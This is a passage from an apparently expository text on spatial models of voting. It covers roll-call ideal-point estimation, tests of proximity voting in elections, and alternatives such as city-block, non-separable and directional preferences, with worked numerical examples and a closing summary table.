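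Real members do not always vote for the nearer policy, so we add a random term to the gain to represent influences other than distance, such as a promise to a colleague. The probability of a yes vote is then F(α + β·p), where F is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The vector β is 2(y − x) and the number α is |x|² − |y|², both divided by the scale of the random term. If that scale is 4 and F is the logistic curve, the probability of a yes vote is 32% for A, 96% for B and 10% for C.

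If we knew the ideal points, we could estimate each vote's coefficients with an ordinary logistic regression. Because we don't, we have to estimate the ideal points and the coefficients together. (Psychologists use the same formula for exams, with pupils in place of legislators, questions in place of votes and ability in place of the ideal point.) A legislature usually votes often enough for us to estimate both. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,225 votes by 451 members of the 118th US House (2023–2025). That gives up to 552,475 individual choices from which to estimate the roughly 4,600 unknown numbers in a two-dimensional model.

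### What the votes leave undetermined

The formula contains the ideal points only in the combination α + β·p, so many different maps predict the same votes. We can move every ideal point by the same amount and adjust α, or double every coordinate and halve β. We can also rotate the map or swap left and right, as long as we change β to match. Researchers therefore fix the origin, scale and orientation by convention, for example by setting the average ideal point to zero and the spread to one, and putting Democrats on the left.

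We can stretch one axis and not the other if β shrinks to compensate. If all members had elliptical indifference curves of the same shape, the right stretch would turn the ellipses into circles without changing any predicted vote. This kind of roll-call analysis therefore cannot show that a million too much on roads bothers members as much as a million too much on parks.

The positions of the policies are even less certain. A vote between (1, 3) and (3, 2) gives A, B and C the same gains as the vote between (0, 1) and (2, 0), because both policies have moved the same distance in the same direction, parallel to the dividing line. We can estimate from the votes where that line lies and how sharply it separates yes from no, but not what the bill proposed.

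### NOMINATE, Bayesian estimation and optimal classification

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method, NOMINATE, in the 1980s. It uses Gaussian utility instead of quadratic loss. The program estimates the vote parameters with the members' positions held fixed, then the positions with the vote parameters held fixed, then the shape of the utility function, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. A later version, DW-NOMINATE, supplies the scores on the website Voteview, which covers every roll call in the history of Congress. According to Voteview's *About the project*, the main dimension has separated liberals from conservatives through most of American history. The other dimension reflects divisions within the parties over issues such as slavery, currency and civil rights.

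Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers proposed a Bayesian method in 2004. It uses quadratic loss and starts from a bell-shaped prior distribution for each unknown. A simulation then draws thousands of complete maps. The better a map accounts for the votes, the more often the simulation draws it. The spread of a member's position across these maps measures how uncertain the estimate is, and the same maps give the probability that a particular member is the median. But the simulation is slow. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) presents a faster method that still gives standard errors, and applies it to the 113th and 118th Houses.

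Voteview's *How The Optimal Classification Scaling Program Works in More than One Dimension* explains that Poole's optimal classification assumes only a Euclidean space and symmetric, single-peaked preferences, and looks for the members' ideal points and the dividing planes that classify the most votes correctly. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the random terms. In one dimension, the program starts with a rough order of the members and puts each vote's dividing point where it causes the fewest errors. It then moves each member to the place with the fewest errors, and repeats both steps.

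Voteview's *Janice and Edith* works through an example with six legislators and five votes. On one vote, the second and third legislators from the left voted yes and the others voted no. A dividing point between the third and fourth legislators misclassifies only the first, while any other point misclassifies at least two. Without probabilities, however, the method gives only the legislators' order on the line, not the distances between them.

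### How many dimensions?

Lee and colleagues report that the two-dimensional Bayesian model correctly classifies 94.2% of the votes in the 118th House. High accuracy can be easy to achieve, because if 95% of members vote yes, predicting that everyone votes yes is 95% correct. Political scientists therefore also compare the model's errors with those of a rule that assigns every member to the majority side of each vote. The aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) is 0.839 here, so the model makes about 84% fewer errors than that rule. Together, these figures imply that the rule would misclassify about 36% of the votes.

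To choose the number of dimensions, researchers add one at a time and see how much the fit improves. An extra dimension almost always improves the fit to the votes used in the estimate, so a fairer check is to predict votes left out of it. Lee and colleagues found little gain beyond two dimensions in their distance-based model. One dimension accounts for most votes in Congress, and the political scientist Adam Bonica notes that this success has led researchers to see Congress as fundamentally one-dimensional.

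That conclusion does not follow from the fit. Suppose members of two parties hold independent views on fifty issues but always vote with their leaders. Any line that puts one party to the left of the other then classifies every vote correctly, even though the members' views don't fall along one dimension. Leaders may also keep an issue off the agenda when it divides their own party, so members never reveal that disagreement. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) treats nearby ideal points as evidence of similar voting records, and warns that interpreting them politically requires a deep understanding of the institution.

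A related problem arises when researchers use the estimates to explain votes. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) points out that extreme members may seem more loyal to their parties partly because the same votes are used to measure both extremity and loyalty. When ideal points are estimated from several kinds of data, more extreme members also tend to be more loyal, which suggests that the link is not entirely an artefact.

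The effect of each added dimension is easier to see in a small body. Nine judges can divide between two sides in 512 ways. If they stand in a fixed order on a line, a dividing point can produce only 18 of these, including just two of the 126 possible five-member majorities. In a plane, a dividing line can produce up to 74. In eight dimensions all 512 are possible, so no vote could be evidence against the model. *Computational geometry and the U.S. Supreme Court* (2018) studies which coalitions are possible in each dimension and illustrates them with the court's cases.

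### Protest votes and newer models

With quadratic loss, the probability of voting for the left-wing side rises steadily as a member's ideal point moves left. A member who rejects a left-wing bill because it does not go far enough therefore appears more right-wing than they are. According to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*, standard models rank Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other progressives in "the Squad" between the 56th and 187th most liberal members of the House. When the researchers allowed for protest votes, which are only about 1% to 3% of votes, these members held six of the seven most liberal positions.

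A protest vote contradicts proximity voting. If the current policy is at 0 and the bill is at −2, a member with an ideal point of −10 is closer to the bill but may vote against it, either in the hope that its defeat will lead to a bolder bill or to send a message. The model of a single vote includes neither motive. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) detects such votes while estimating the ideal points, and applies this method to the Houses of 2019 to 2022.

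Lee and colleagues instead give each bill a single position and model a yes vote as less likely the further the member is from it in plain distance. They also adjust for members who often vote yes and bills with broad support. In their map of the 118th House, resolutions to withdraw troops from Syria and Somalia lie between the Squad and the Freedom Caucus, a conservative Republican faction. Those two groups supplied most of the resolutions' support.

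This model classifies 94.3% of the votes correctly, about the same as the Bayesian model. But it was less accurate when Lee and colleagues held back a fifth of the votes and predicted them. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.075, compared with 0.046 for the Bayesian model. The new map may be easier to interpret, but the model leaves out the status quo, so members no longer compare two policies. Part of the argument for the model is that squared distances violate the triangle inequality (on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the two steps through 1 add up to 2). This matters for measuring how tightly a faction clusters, but it doesn't affect which of two policies is closer.

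Sooahn Shin, Johan Lim and Jong Hee Park proposed a model in 2024 that uses city-block distance, which, unlike Euclidean distance, changes when the axes are rotated. A gap of 3 on one issue and 4 on another is a city-block distance of 7, but that distance becomes 5 if we rotate the axes until one runs along the gap. Votes can therefore show which orientation fits best, although swapping or reversing the axes doesn't change the fit.

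*Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025) analyses Colombian roll calls with a Euclidean model and with a model that places ideal points on a circle. On a circle, the far left and the far right can be neighbours, so they can vote together against the centre even though each member has only one coordinate.

### When votes can contradict the model

All these methods assume some version of the spatial model. To test it, we need combinations of votes that it rules out, and these are hard to find if we can also choose the policies' positions to fit the votes. Tasos Kalandrakis studied this problem in 2010, assuming only that voters' utility is concave. If the positions are known, the model rules out some combinations of yes-or-no votes. For example, someone who prefers a road budget of 0 to 1 must have an ideal point below 1, and someone who prefers 3 to 2 must have one above 2, so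 nobody with single-peaked preferences can vote both ways. Kalandrakis derived restrictions of this kind on where ideal points can lie. He also proved that if the positions are unknown, votes place no joint restriction on the voters' ideal points, even on a line. This is because the two policies in each vote might lie on opposite sides of every ideal point, and voters with asymmetric preferences could then choose either.

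Degan and Merlo (2009), in *Do voters vote ideologically?*, showed that when candidates' positions are known but ordinary voters' ideal points are not, a single election can never contradict proximity voting. The region closest to each candidate contains at least that candidate's own position, so some ideal point explains a vote for any candidate.

When someone votes in several elections at once, their ideal point must lie in the region of every candidate they choose, and these regions may not overlap. Suppose the candidates for president stand at (0, 0) and (2, 0), those for the Senate at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and those for the House at (0, 0) and (3, 3). Anyone who votes for (0, 0) in the first two elections must want less than 1 on each issue, and therefore less than 2 in total. But only people who want more than 3 in total are closer to (3, 3), so no ideal point can explain voting for (0,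 0) in the first two elections and (3, 3) in the third.

Three elections with two candidates each allow eight combinations of votes, but their three dividing lines split a plane into at most seven regions. Four elections allow 16 combinations but at most 11 regions, and five allow 32 combinations but at most 16 regions. Degan and Merlo prove that proximity voting is testable whenever there are more elections than dimensions. If every election has only two candidates, it is otherwise untestable, except in special cases such as parallel dividing lines.

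They then applied this result to the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, in seven presidential election years from 1972 to 2000. They took the candidates' positions from NOMINATE scores. On a line, 96.7% of 6,240 people cast votes for president and the House that were consistent with some ideal point. Adding Senate votes reduced the figure to 92.2%. In a plane, the votes of 99.7% of the 3,736 people who voted in all three elections were consistent with the model.

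These figures make the model look better than it is. Someone who voted by coin toss in all three elections would pass the two-dimensional test seven times out of eight. Candidates who never served in Congress have no score, so Degan and Merlo gave each of them whichever plausible position made the most votes consistent with the model, which makes the percentages upper limits.

Degan and Merlo also argue that the test works if people weigh the issues differently, provided that each person's weights stay the same across elections. There are still at most seven possible combinations of votes, but which one is impossible can depend on the weights. Suppose someone has an ideal point of (1.8, 1.8) and a squared distance of u² + v² − uv, where u and v are the gaps on the two issues. The squared distance is then 3.24 from (0, 0), 3.64 from (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1.44 from (3, 3). This person therefore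 casts the combination of votes that Euclidean preferences ruled out.

### Rejection in three American elections

Henry and Mourifié (2013), in *Euclidean revealed preferences*, designed a test that allows for such differences. Their data cover 1,549 people who voted for president, senator and representative in 2000, 2004 or 2008. Of these, 1,183 chose the same party for all three offices, and 50 (3.2%) chose the combination that Euclidean preferences rule out. Violations fell from 28 among 602 voters in 2000 to 5 among 514 in 2008.

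The test assumes that each voter has elliptical indifference curves, whose shape is drawn at random from a distribution. Given the candidates' positions, each shape makes one combination of votes impossible. For any set of combinations, the share of voters who choose a combination in the set therefore cannot exceed the probability of drawing a shape that permits at least one of them. Henry and Mourifié searched distributions with a wide range of averages and spreads for one that met all these limits, allowing for sampling error. They found none and rejected the model at the 99% level.

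The rejection is statistically strong, but it depends on a small number of voters. The test treats the reported votes and the candidates' estimated positions as exact, whereas Degan and Merlo thought that measurement error could explain a violation rate of a few percent. The result also depends on how missing positions are filled in. For 2000, the only year both studies cover, Degan and Merlo find that 0.2% of voters violate the two-dimensional model, and Henry and Mourifié find 4.7%. Both studies filled in the missing positions in the model's favour, but Degan and Merlo could choose from all members of the same party and chamber in a region, while Henry and Mourifié could choose only from the candidate's party and district. Degan and Merlo's wider choice may account for much of the difference.

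Henry and Mourifié then added a random term for each candidate to every voter's utility, which they interpret as valence, although it can differ from voter to voter. A large enough term could explain any votes, so they looked for the smallest one that made the model fit. For the three elections together, its standard deviation must be at least 0.13, about a fifth of the average squared distance between Democratic and Republican candidates (0.62). When the term could take only two values, the minimum fell from 0.12 in 2000 to 0.09 in 2004 and 0.06 in 2008.

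With the smallest term that fits the combined data, voters give the social dimension only about a third as much weight as the liberal–conservative one. Circular indifference curves fit only with a larger term. The results suggest that distance explains much of how people vote, but that voters do not weight NOMINATE's two dimensions equally.

### The size of the error

A model can fail a statistical test and still be a good approximation, so it helps to measure the size of its error. Thorburn and colleagues do this for rankings by counting the swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn a voter's ranking into one the model can represent. For example, if one of four candidates in a plane is inside the triangle formed by the others, no voter can rank that candidate last, which rules out six of the 24 possible rankings. One swap is enough to correct each of these six. If a voter is equally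 likely to have any of the 24 rankings, the expected error is a quarter of a swap, or about 4% of the maximum of six swaps between two rankings.

Thorburn and colleagues prove a lower limit on the model's error for larger cases. They consider fitting the best possible map to a profile and then drawing one more ranking at random. In some cases, the expected error for the new ranking is at least 7% of the maximum, so the model puts a randomly chosen pair of candidates in the wrong order at least 7% of the time. The proof requires the profile to contain at least as many different rankings as the space can represent. The true error may be larger, because they count only the rankings that longer Condorcet cycles exclude.

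The 7% figure does not estimate the error for real electorates, whose preferences have regularities that a map with few dimensions can capture. For example, someone who ranks one left-wing candidate first is unlikely to rank a very similar candidate last. Even so, Zeitlin and Coupette cite five studies, including Henry and Mourifié's, that found low-dimensional Euclidean models fit real data poorly.

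## Preferences that distance does not describe

If voters care less about social issues than about the liberal–conservative divide, as Henry and Mourifié's results suggest, their indifference curves are ellipses. How much this changes the spatial model depends on whether all voters' ellipses have the same shape.

### Unequal weights

Suppose a voter with ideal point p has the loss w₁(x₁ − p₁)² + w₂(x₂ − p₂)², where the weights are positive. If A (0, 0), B (4, 0) and C (0, 3) all weight parks four times as heavily as roads, measuring parks in units of half a million dollars turns their elliptical indifference curves into circles. C's ideal point becomes (0, 6), and the earlier results apply to the new triangle. Rescaling keeps straight lines straight, so it preserves the median lines and Plott symmetry. But the yolk depends on distances, and its centre moves from (1, 1) to about (1.39, 0.70)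 in the original units.

If voters weight the issues differently, no single rescaling of the axes makes all their preferences Euclidean. Suppose three members have ideal points (0, 0), (2, 2) and (−1, −1), with roads on the first axis and parks on the second. With Euclidean preferences, (0, 0) is unbeaten under majority rule because it lies between the other two points. But suppose the member at (2, 2) weights roads four times as heavily as parks, and the member at (−1, −1) does the opposite. Both then prefer (0.5, −0.5) to (0, 0), because each gains on the issue they care more about and gives up ground on the other. The weighted squared distance from the ideal point falls from 20 to 15.25 for the member at (2, 2) and from 5 to 3.25 for the member at (−1, −1).

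We can also no longer predict a vote by counting ideal points on either side of a line.

### When one issue depends on another

The loss can also contain a cross term that links the issues:

(x₁ − p₁)² + 2b(x₁ − p₁)(x₂ − p₂) + (x₂ − p₂)², with b between −1 and 1.

If b is zero, preferences are separable. Otherwise, a member who must accept a parks budget of x₂ wants a road budget of p₁ − b(x₂ − p₂), which follows from setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero. If b is positive, the budgets are substitutes, and a member who gets more parks spending than they wanted prefers less road spending. If b is negative, they are complements, like a stadium and the road to it.

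If all members share the same b, stretching the plane along its diagonals turns their ellipses back into circles, so the committee still has no core. But the order of separate votes now matters. Let b be 0.5 for A, B and C. Suppose they vote on the first budget as if the second will stay at last year's level. If they vote on roads first, they want 0, 4 and 1.5 for roads, so the committee adopts 1.5 for roads and then 1.25 for parks. If they vote on parks first, it adopts 2 for parks and then 0.5 for roads. With Euclidean preferences, both orders lead to (0, 0).

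Lacy (2001), in *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*, applied this idea to opinion polls. A respondent asked about roads first assumes that parks will stay as they are, while one asked about parks first takes their own answer on parks as given. With b = 0.5, C asks for 1.5 million more for roads if the roads question comes first, but for nothing more if C has already asked for three million for parks. Lacy proved in the *Errata* (2001) that question order matters when preferences are non-separable and the respondent's wish on the earlier issue differs from what they believe the current policy to be.

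In a survey of Franklin County, Ohio, Lacy found that much of the public had non-separable preferences. A companion article, *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001), used two survey experiments to confirm that such preferences explain why answers change with question order, while political information, partisanship and ideology do not. People whose answers shift may therefore have stable preferences that single-issue questions miss.

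Ballots that treat each issue separately have the same problem. Suppose three voters in a town decide whether to build a library, a pool and a theatre. Each wants a different pair of projects and ranks building all three last because of the taxes. If each votes for the two projects they want and against the third, every project passes two to one and the town builds all three. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that issue-by-issue majorities can select an outcome that every voter ranks last, and give a real example of a related paradox from a vote on the Internet.

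They find that voting on the issues in sequence or trading votes prevents this worst case. In the town, once the first two projects have passed, everyone rejects the third. They also consider voting on whole packages as a remedy, but ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 packages.

Strategic voters still face this difficulty when all the votes take place at once. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, call it a "political exposure problem", because the best vote on one issue depends on how the others turn out. A vote matters only when it decides the issue, so a voter has to estimate how the other issues will turn out in those cases. Ahn and Oliveros prove that an equilibrium exists if the issues are complements, or if the distribution of voters' values has full support, meaning that no pattern of values is ruled out.

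Linked issues can also help a candidate. In *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, Lacy and Niou consider a candidate whose party's reputation ties them to a losing position on one issue. If that position is a tax rise, and some of its opponents would accept it as long as the money went to schools, the candidate may win by campaigning on taxes and schools together.

### City-block distance

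Under city-block distance, a voter adds up the gaps on each issue, so indifference curves are diamonds. This makes (0, 0) unbeaten in the three-member committee. It is A's ideal point, so a rival (u, v) needs the votes of both B and C. B gains only if u > |v| and C gains only if v > |u|, and these conditions cannot both hold. The package (1.44, 1.92) beats (0, 0) under Euclidean preferences, but its city-block distance from B is 4.48, compared with 4 for (0, 0), so B votes against it.

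The result holds for any odd number of voters and two issues, if all voters weight the issues alike. Humphreys and Laver (2009), in *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, credit an early version to Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor in 1971. Suppose the two medians are at (0, 0) and a rival raises the road budget by at least as much as it changes the parks budget. Everyone whose ideal road budget is at or below the median loses the full road increase and can gain no more than the parks change. These voters are a majority, and none of them prefers the rival. The same argument covers rivals that cut the road budget or change the parks budget more than the road budget.

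Every other policy can be beaten, because a majority would prefer to move some budget to its median. Unlike Plott symmetry, this equilibrium persists when the ideal points change slightly.

With three issues, two smaller changes can together outweigh the largest one. Humphreys and Laver give an example with ideal points (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and two voters at (−1, −1, −1). The median on every issue is 0, but in city-block distance the first three voters are each 1 away from (1, 1, 1) and 2 away from (0, 0, 0), so a majority prefers (1, 1, 1). With this distance, three voters always have an unbeaten policy, for any number of issues. In larger groups, the chance of an unbeaten policy falls quickly when ideal points are drawn independently from a bell curve.

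| Voters | 2 issues | 3 issues | 4 issues | 5 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 66% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 100% | 39% | 6% | 1% |
| 15 | 100% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

These are simulation estimates. The chance is higher when a voter's position on one issue predicts their position on others, because more voters then have others in the exactly opposite region of the space. Disciplined parties can also raise it. A party that can form a majority with any single other party holds the median on every issue where it is not at either end. With eight parties placed at random, such a party holds the median on a given issue 75% of the time.

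Whether a policy can be beaten depends heavily on the assumption that voters weight the issues equally. If B counts road gaps double, B and C both prefer (1, 1.5) to (0, 0). For three voters with random ideal points and random weights on two issues, Humphreys and Laver put the chance of an unbeaten policy at one in nine.

They also tested distance measures between city-block and Euclidean, using p-norms with p between 1 and 2. As p approached 1, the set of policies that beat the median shrank towards nothing, but some of these policies remained far from the median. If the voters' ideal points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the last two voters prefer (0.99, 0.99) to the median, (0, 0), for every p above 1. The median is therefore a reliable prediction only if something else, such as the difficulty of changing policy, discourages voters from switching for very small gains.

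Humphreys and Laver base their case for city-block distance on psychology. In experiments on similarity, people tend to add up differences when they perceive the features of an object separately. The political evidence is thinner, but they cite three studies in which city-block distance did better than Euclidean, two of them on voters' ratings of Norwegian parties and American presidential candidates.

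Rivero (2011), in *Integrality and Separability in Multidimensional Voting Models*, estimated p from surveys after regional elections in Galicia, the Basque Country and Catalonia, where parties compete over both ideology and nationalism, and found strong support for city-block distance in all three regions. Ozdemir, in *The Behavioral Foundations of the Spatial Model*, used election surveys from different countries and also found little support for Euclidean distance.

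Judging whether two objects are similar, however, is a different task from choosing a policy, and Humphreys and Laver themselves call the question open. Rivero points out that the usual formula, a sum of squared gaps, can represent either squared Euclidean distance or city-block distance with a squared penalty on each issue, so an estimate of p also depends on what the researcher assumes about the loss. Leaving out respondents who could not place themselves or the parties also distorted Rivero's estimates of p.

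City-block distance also requires the researcher to know which issues voters have in mind. If the three committee members think about total spending and the difference between the two budgets, the unbeaten policy is (1.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 0).

### Lopsided and two-peaked preferences

Black's theorem does not require symmetric preferences, so on a line the median ideal point still wins when voters dislike a shortfall more than an excess. The asymmetry matters when candidates stand away from the median. If the median voter wants 4 million for roads and finds each missing million twice as bad as each extra one, that voter is indifferent between a candidate at 3 million and one at 6 million. Martínez-Mora and Puy (2010) use such preferences to explain why rival candidates may stand at unequal distances from the median.

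They measure the bias with the third derivative of the voter's utility u. Near a peak at p,

u(p + t) − u(p − t) ≈ u‴(p) · t³/3,

so a positive third derivative means that the voter prefers too much to equally too little. Martínez-Mora and Puy find that voters' aversion to risk, and corruption that makes public spending less effective, tilt preferences towards too little.

Preferences with two peaks are a more serious problem, because a single voter who has them can create a Condorcet cycle even when the options lie on one line. Suppose a town can fund its schools at a low, medium or high level. One voter ranks the levels low, medium, high, and another ranks them medium, high, low. The third wants excellent public schools but would otherwise pay for a private one and keep taxes down, so this voter ranks them high, low, medium. Low then beats medium, medium beats high and high beats low, each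 by two votes to one.

Glazer and Grofman (1988) argue in *Limitations of the spatial model* that ordinary tastes often produce such preferences, because governments deal with public goods and with the side effects of one activity on another. A town might, for example, divide land between an airport and housing. Noise spoils the homes, and the homes restrict flights, so an even split may deliver less of both than a compromise normally would. A voter who likes balanced combinations of flights and quiet homes may still prefer either use of the land to the even split. The voter's tastes for flights and quiet homes are convex, meaning that a mixture is never worse than both of its ingredients, but their preferences over the feasible policies are not.

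### Direction instead of distance

In 1989 George Rabinowitz and Stuart Macdonald proposed that voters respond to which side a candidate takes and how intensely, rather than to distance. With a neutral point N, a voter at v gives a candidate at c the score

Σ (vⱼ − Nⱼ)(cⱼ − Nⱼ),

added up over the issues. On a single issue with N = 0, a voter at 1 prefers a candidate at 3 to one at 0.5, although the second is much closer. Scores would rise without limit as candidates became more extreme, so Rabinowitz and Macdonald added a region of acceptability, outside which voters penalise a candidate.

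Candidates then no longer converge on the median. Suppose the five committee members with ideal points 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12 regard 3 million as neutral. The three members above 3 always prefer the larger of two acceptable budgets, so 10 beats 4, and two candidates would propose ever larger budgets until they reached the limit of acceptability. Linhart and Shikano (2009), in *A basic tool set for a generalized directional model*, develop tools for analysing coalitions and legislatures under directional preferences, since earlier work had derived such tools only for distance models.

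The two theories are harder to tell apart than this example suggests. With the neutral point at the origin, squared distance expands to

−|c − v|² = 2v·c − |c|² − |v|².

Under quadratic proximity, a voter at v gives a candidate at c the utility −|v − c|² = 2v·c − |c|² − |v|². The last term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the voter's choice, and the first is twice the directional score. The two theories therefore differ only in |c|², the penalty for a candidate's extremity. If all voters see a candidate in the same place, that penalty is a fixed amount per candidate, like valence. Once the researcher allows for valence, the votes in one election cannot distinguish quadratic proximity from direction.

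Letting each respondent say where the parties stand breaks the deadlock, but respondents may place a party they like closer to themselves, which overstates the support for proximity theory. Rabinowitz and Macdonald, among others, used the average placement instead. Rivero notes that Anders Westholm criticised this approach in a 1997 article whose subtitle calls the defeat of proximity theory "illusory". Whether proximity theory holds up therefore depends heavily on which placements the researcher uses.

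### Preferences under a budget constraint

Spatial models usually take ideal points as given, but how much public spending a voter wants also depends on what it leaves for private use. Suppose a voter divides 12 units of income among private spending, roads and parks, and has utility equal to the sum of the logarithms of the three amounts. The voter's ideal is 4 of each. If parks take 6, the voter splits the remaining 6 equally and wants only 3 for roads. If parks take 2, the voter wants 5 for roads. The voter's preferences over the roads and parks budgets are therefore non-separable, even though the utility function is separable in the three goods. The ideal point also moves with income, and with 15 units it is 5 of each.

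Milyo (2000), in *A problem with Euclidean preferences in spatial models of politics*, concludes that Euclidean preferences over public spending cannot result from a linear budget constraint and a strictly quasiconcave utility function, the textbook kind under which a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either. *A Correction in Elementary Public Choice Geometry* finds that a budget constraint makes shared goods substitutes even for voters with separable tastes, and that issue-by-issue voting therefore works less well than the standard diagrams suggest.

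Milyo's conclusion has an exception. If an extra dollar of private spending is always worth the same to a voter, paying for parks does not make paying for roads more of a burden. If the voter's benefits from each budget are also quadratic and equally curved, the indifference curves are circles. The value of a dollar stays nearly constant when an item takes up a tiny part of a household's taxes, so Euclidean preferences may be a fair approximation for a town's parks. They are much less plausible for the total budgets for health and defence.

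### What could justify the assumption

Another approach is to start with preferences and work out when a space exists whose distances represent them. *Foundations of spatial preferences* (Eguia, 2011) gives the conditions under which we can place objects with several attributes in a space so that a person's utility is linear in city-block distance, quadratic in Euclidean distance, or a power of another such distance.

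The same voter's preferences can fit either city-block or Euclidean distance, depending on how the axes are scaled. Suppose a voter's total loss is a loss on roads plus a loss on parks. If a policy's coordinate on each axis is the size of the loss on that issue, with a minus sign below the peak, the total loss is the city-block distance from the peak. If each coordinate is instead the square root of that loss, with the same sign, the total is the squared Euclidean distance.

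The assumption restricts preferences only when one map must represent several voters with different ideal points. Eguia describes the groups of voters whose preferences weighted city-block utilities can represent. Humphreys and Laver cite another result of Eguia's, which derives city-block preferences from neutrality towards risk under some conditions. With city-block distance, C is indifferent between the certain policy (2, 0) and a coin toss between (1, 0) and (3, 0), because the average distance from C's ideal point is 5 in both cases. With straight-line distance, C slightly prefers the certain policy.

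*Spherical Preferences* (2019), by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique, identifies an axiom that leads to Euclidean preferences. A voter who prefers one package of changes to another must still prefer it when we add to both the same change, at right angles to each. If it applied only along the axes, the axiom would resemble separability, under which someone who prefers a road to a park still does if both plans also include a library. Because it applies in every direction, the indifference curves must be circles or spheres. Straight lines, as in the directional model, are the limiting case of an ideal point infinitely far away. Anyone defending Euclidean preferences would have to explain why voters should treat every combination of issues alike, and budget constraints are one reason to think they do not.

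The table lists, for the main results, an assumption about preferences that is enough for each.

| Result | Sufficient assumption |
|---|---|
| On a line, an odd committee's median ideal point beats every other policy | Single-peaked |
| On a line, the majority ranks policies as the median voter does | Euclidean |
| An unbeaten policy exists if k exceeds dn/(d + 1) | Continuous and convex |
| An interior policy that is unbeaten needs voters who pull in opposite directions (n odd) | Smooth |
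| Majority cycles generally include virtually every policy | Continuous, with no two voters' preferences coinciding in any region |
| Each vote moves policy at most 2r outwards, and the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre | Euclidean, or ellipses of one shape after rescaling |
| The uncovered set lies within the Pareto set | Any consistent rankings |
| Medians taken issue by issue are strategy-proof | Separable and single-peaked on each issue |
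| With two issues, those medians are unbeaten (n odd) | City-block with shared weights |
| Every profile fits in min(n, m − 1) dimensions | Distance given by any p-norm |
| Some rule that sees only rankings has a distortion of 3 | Any metric |
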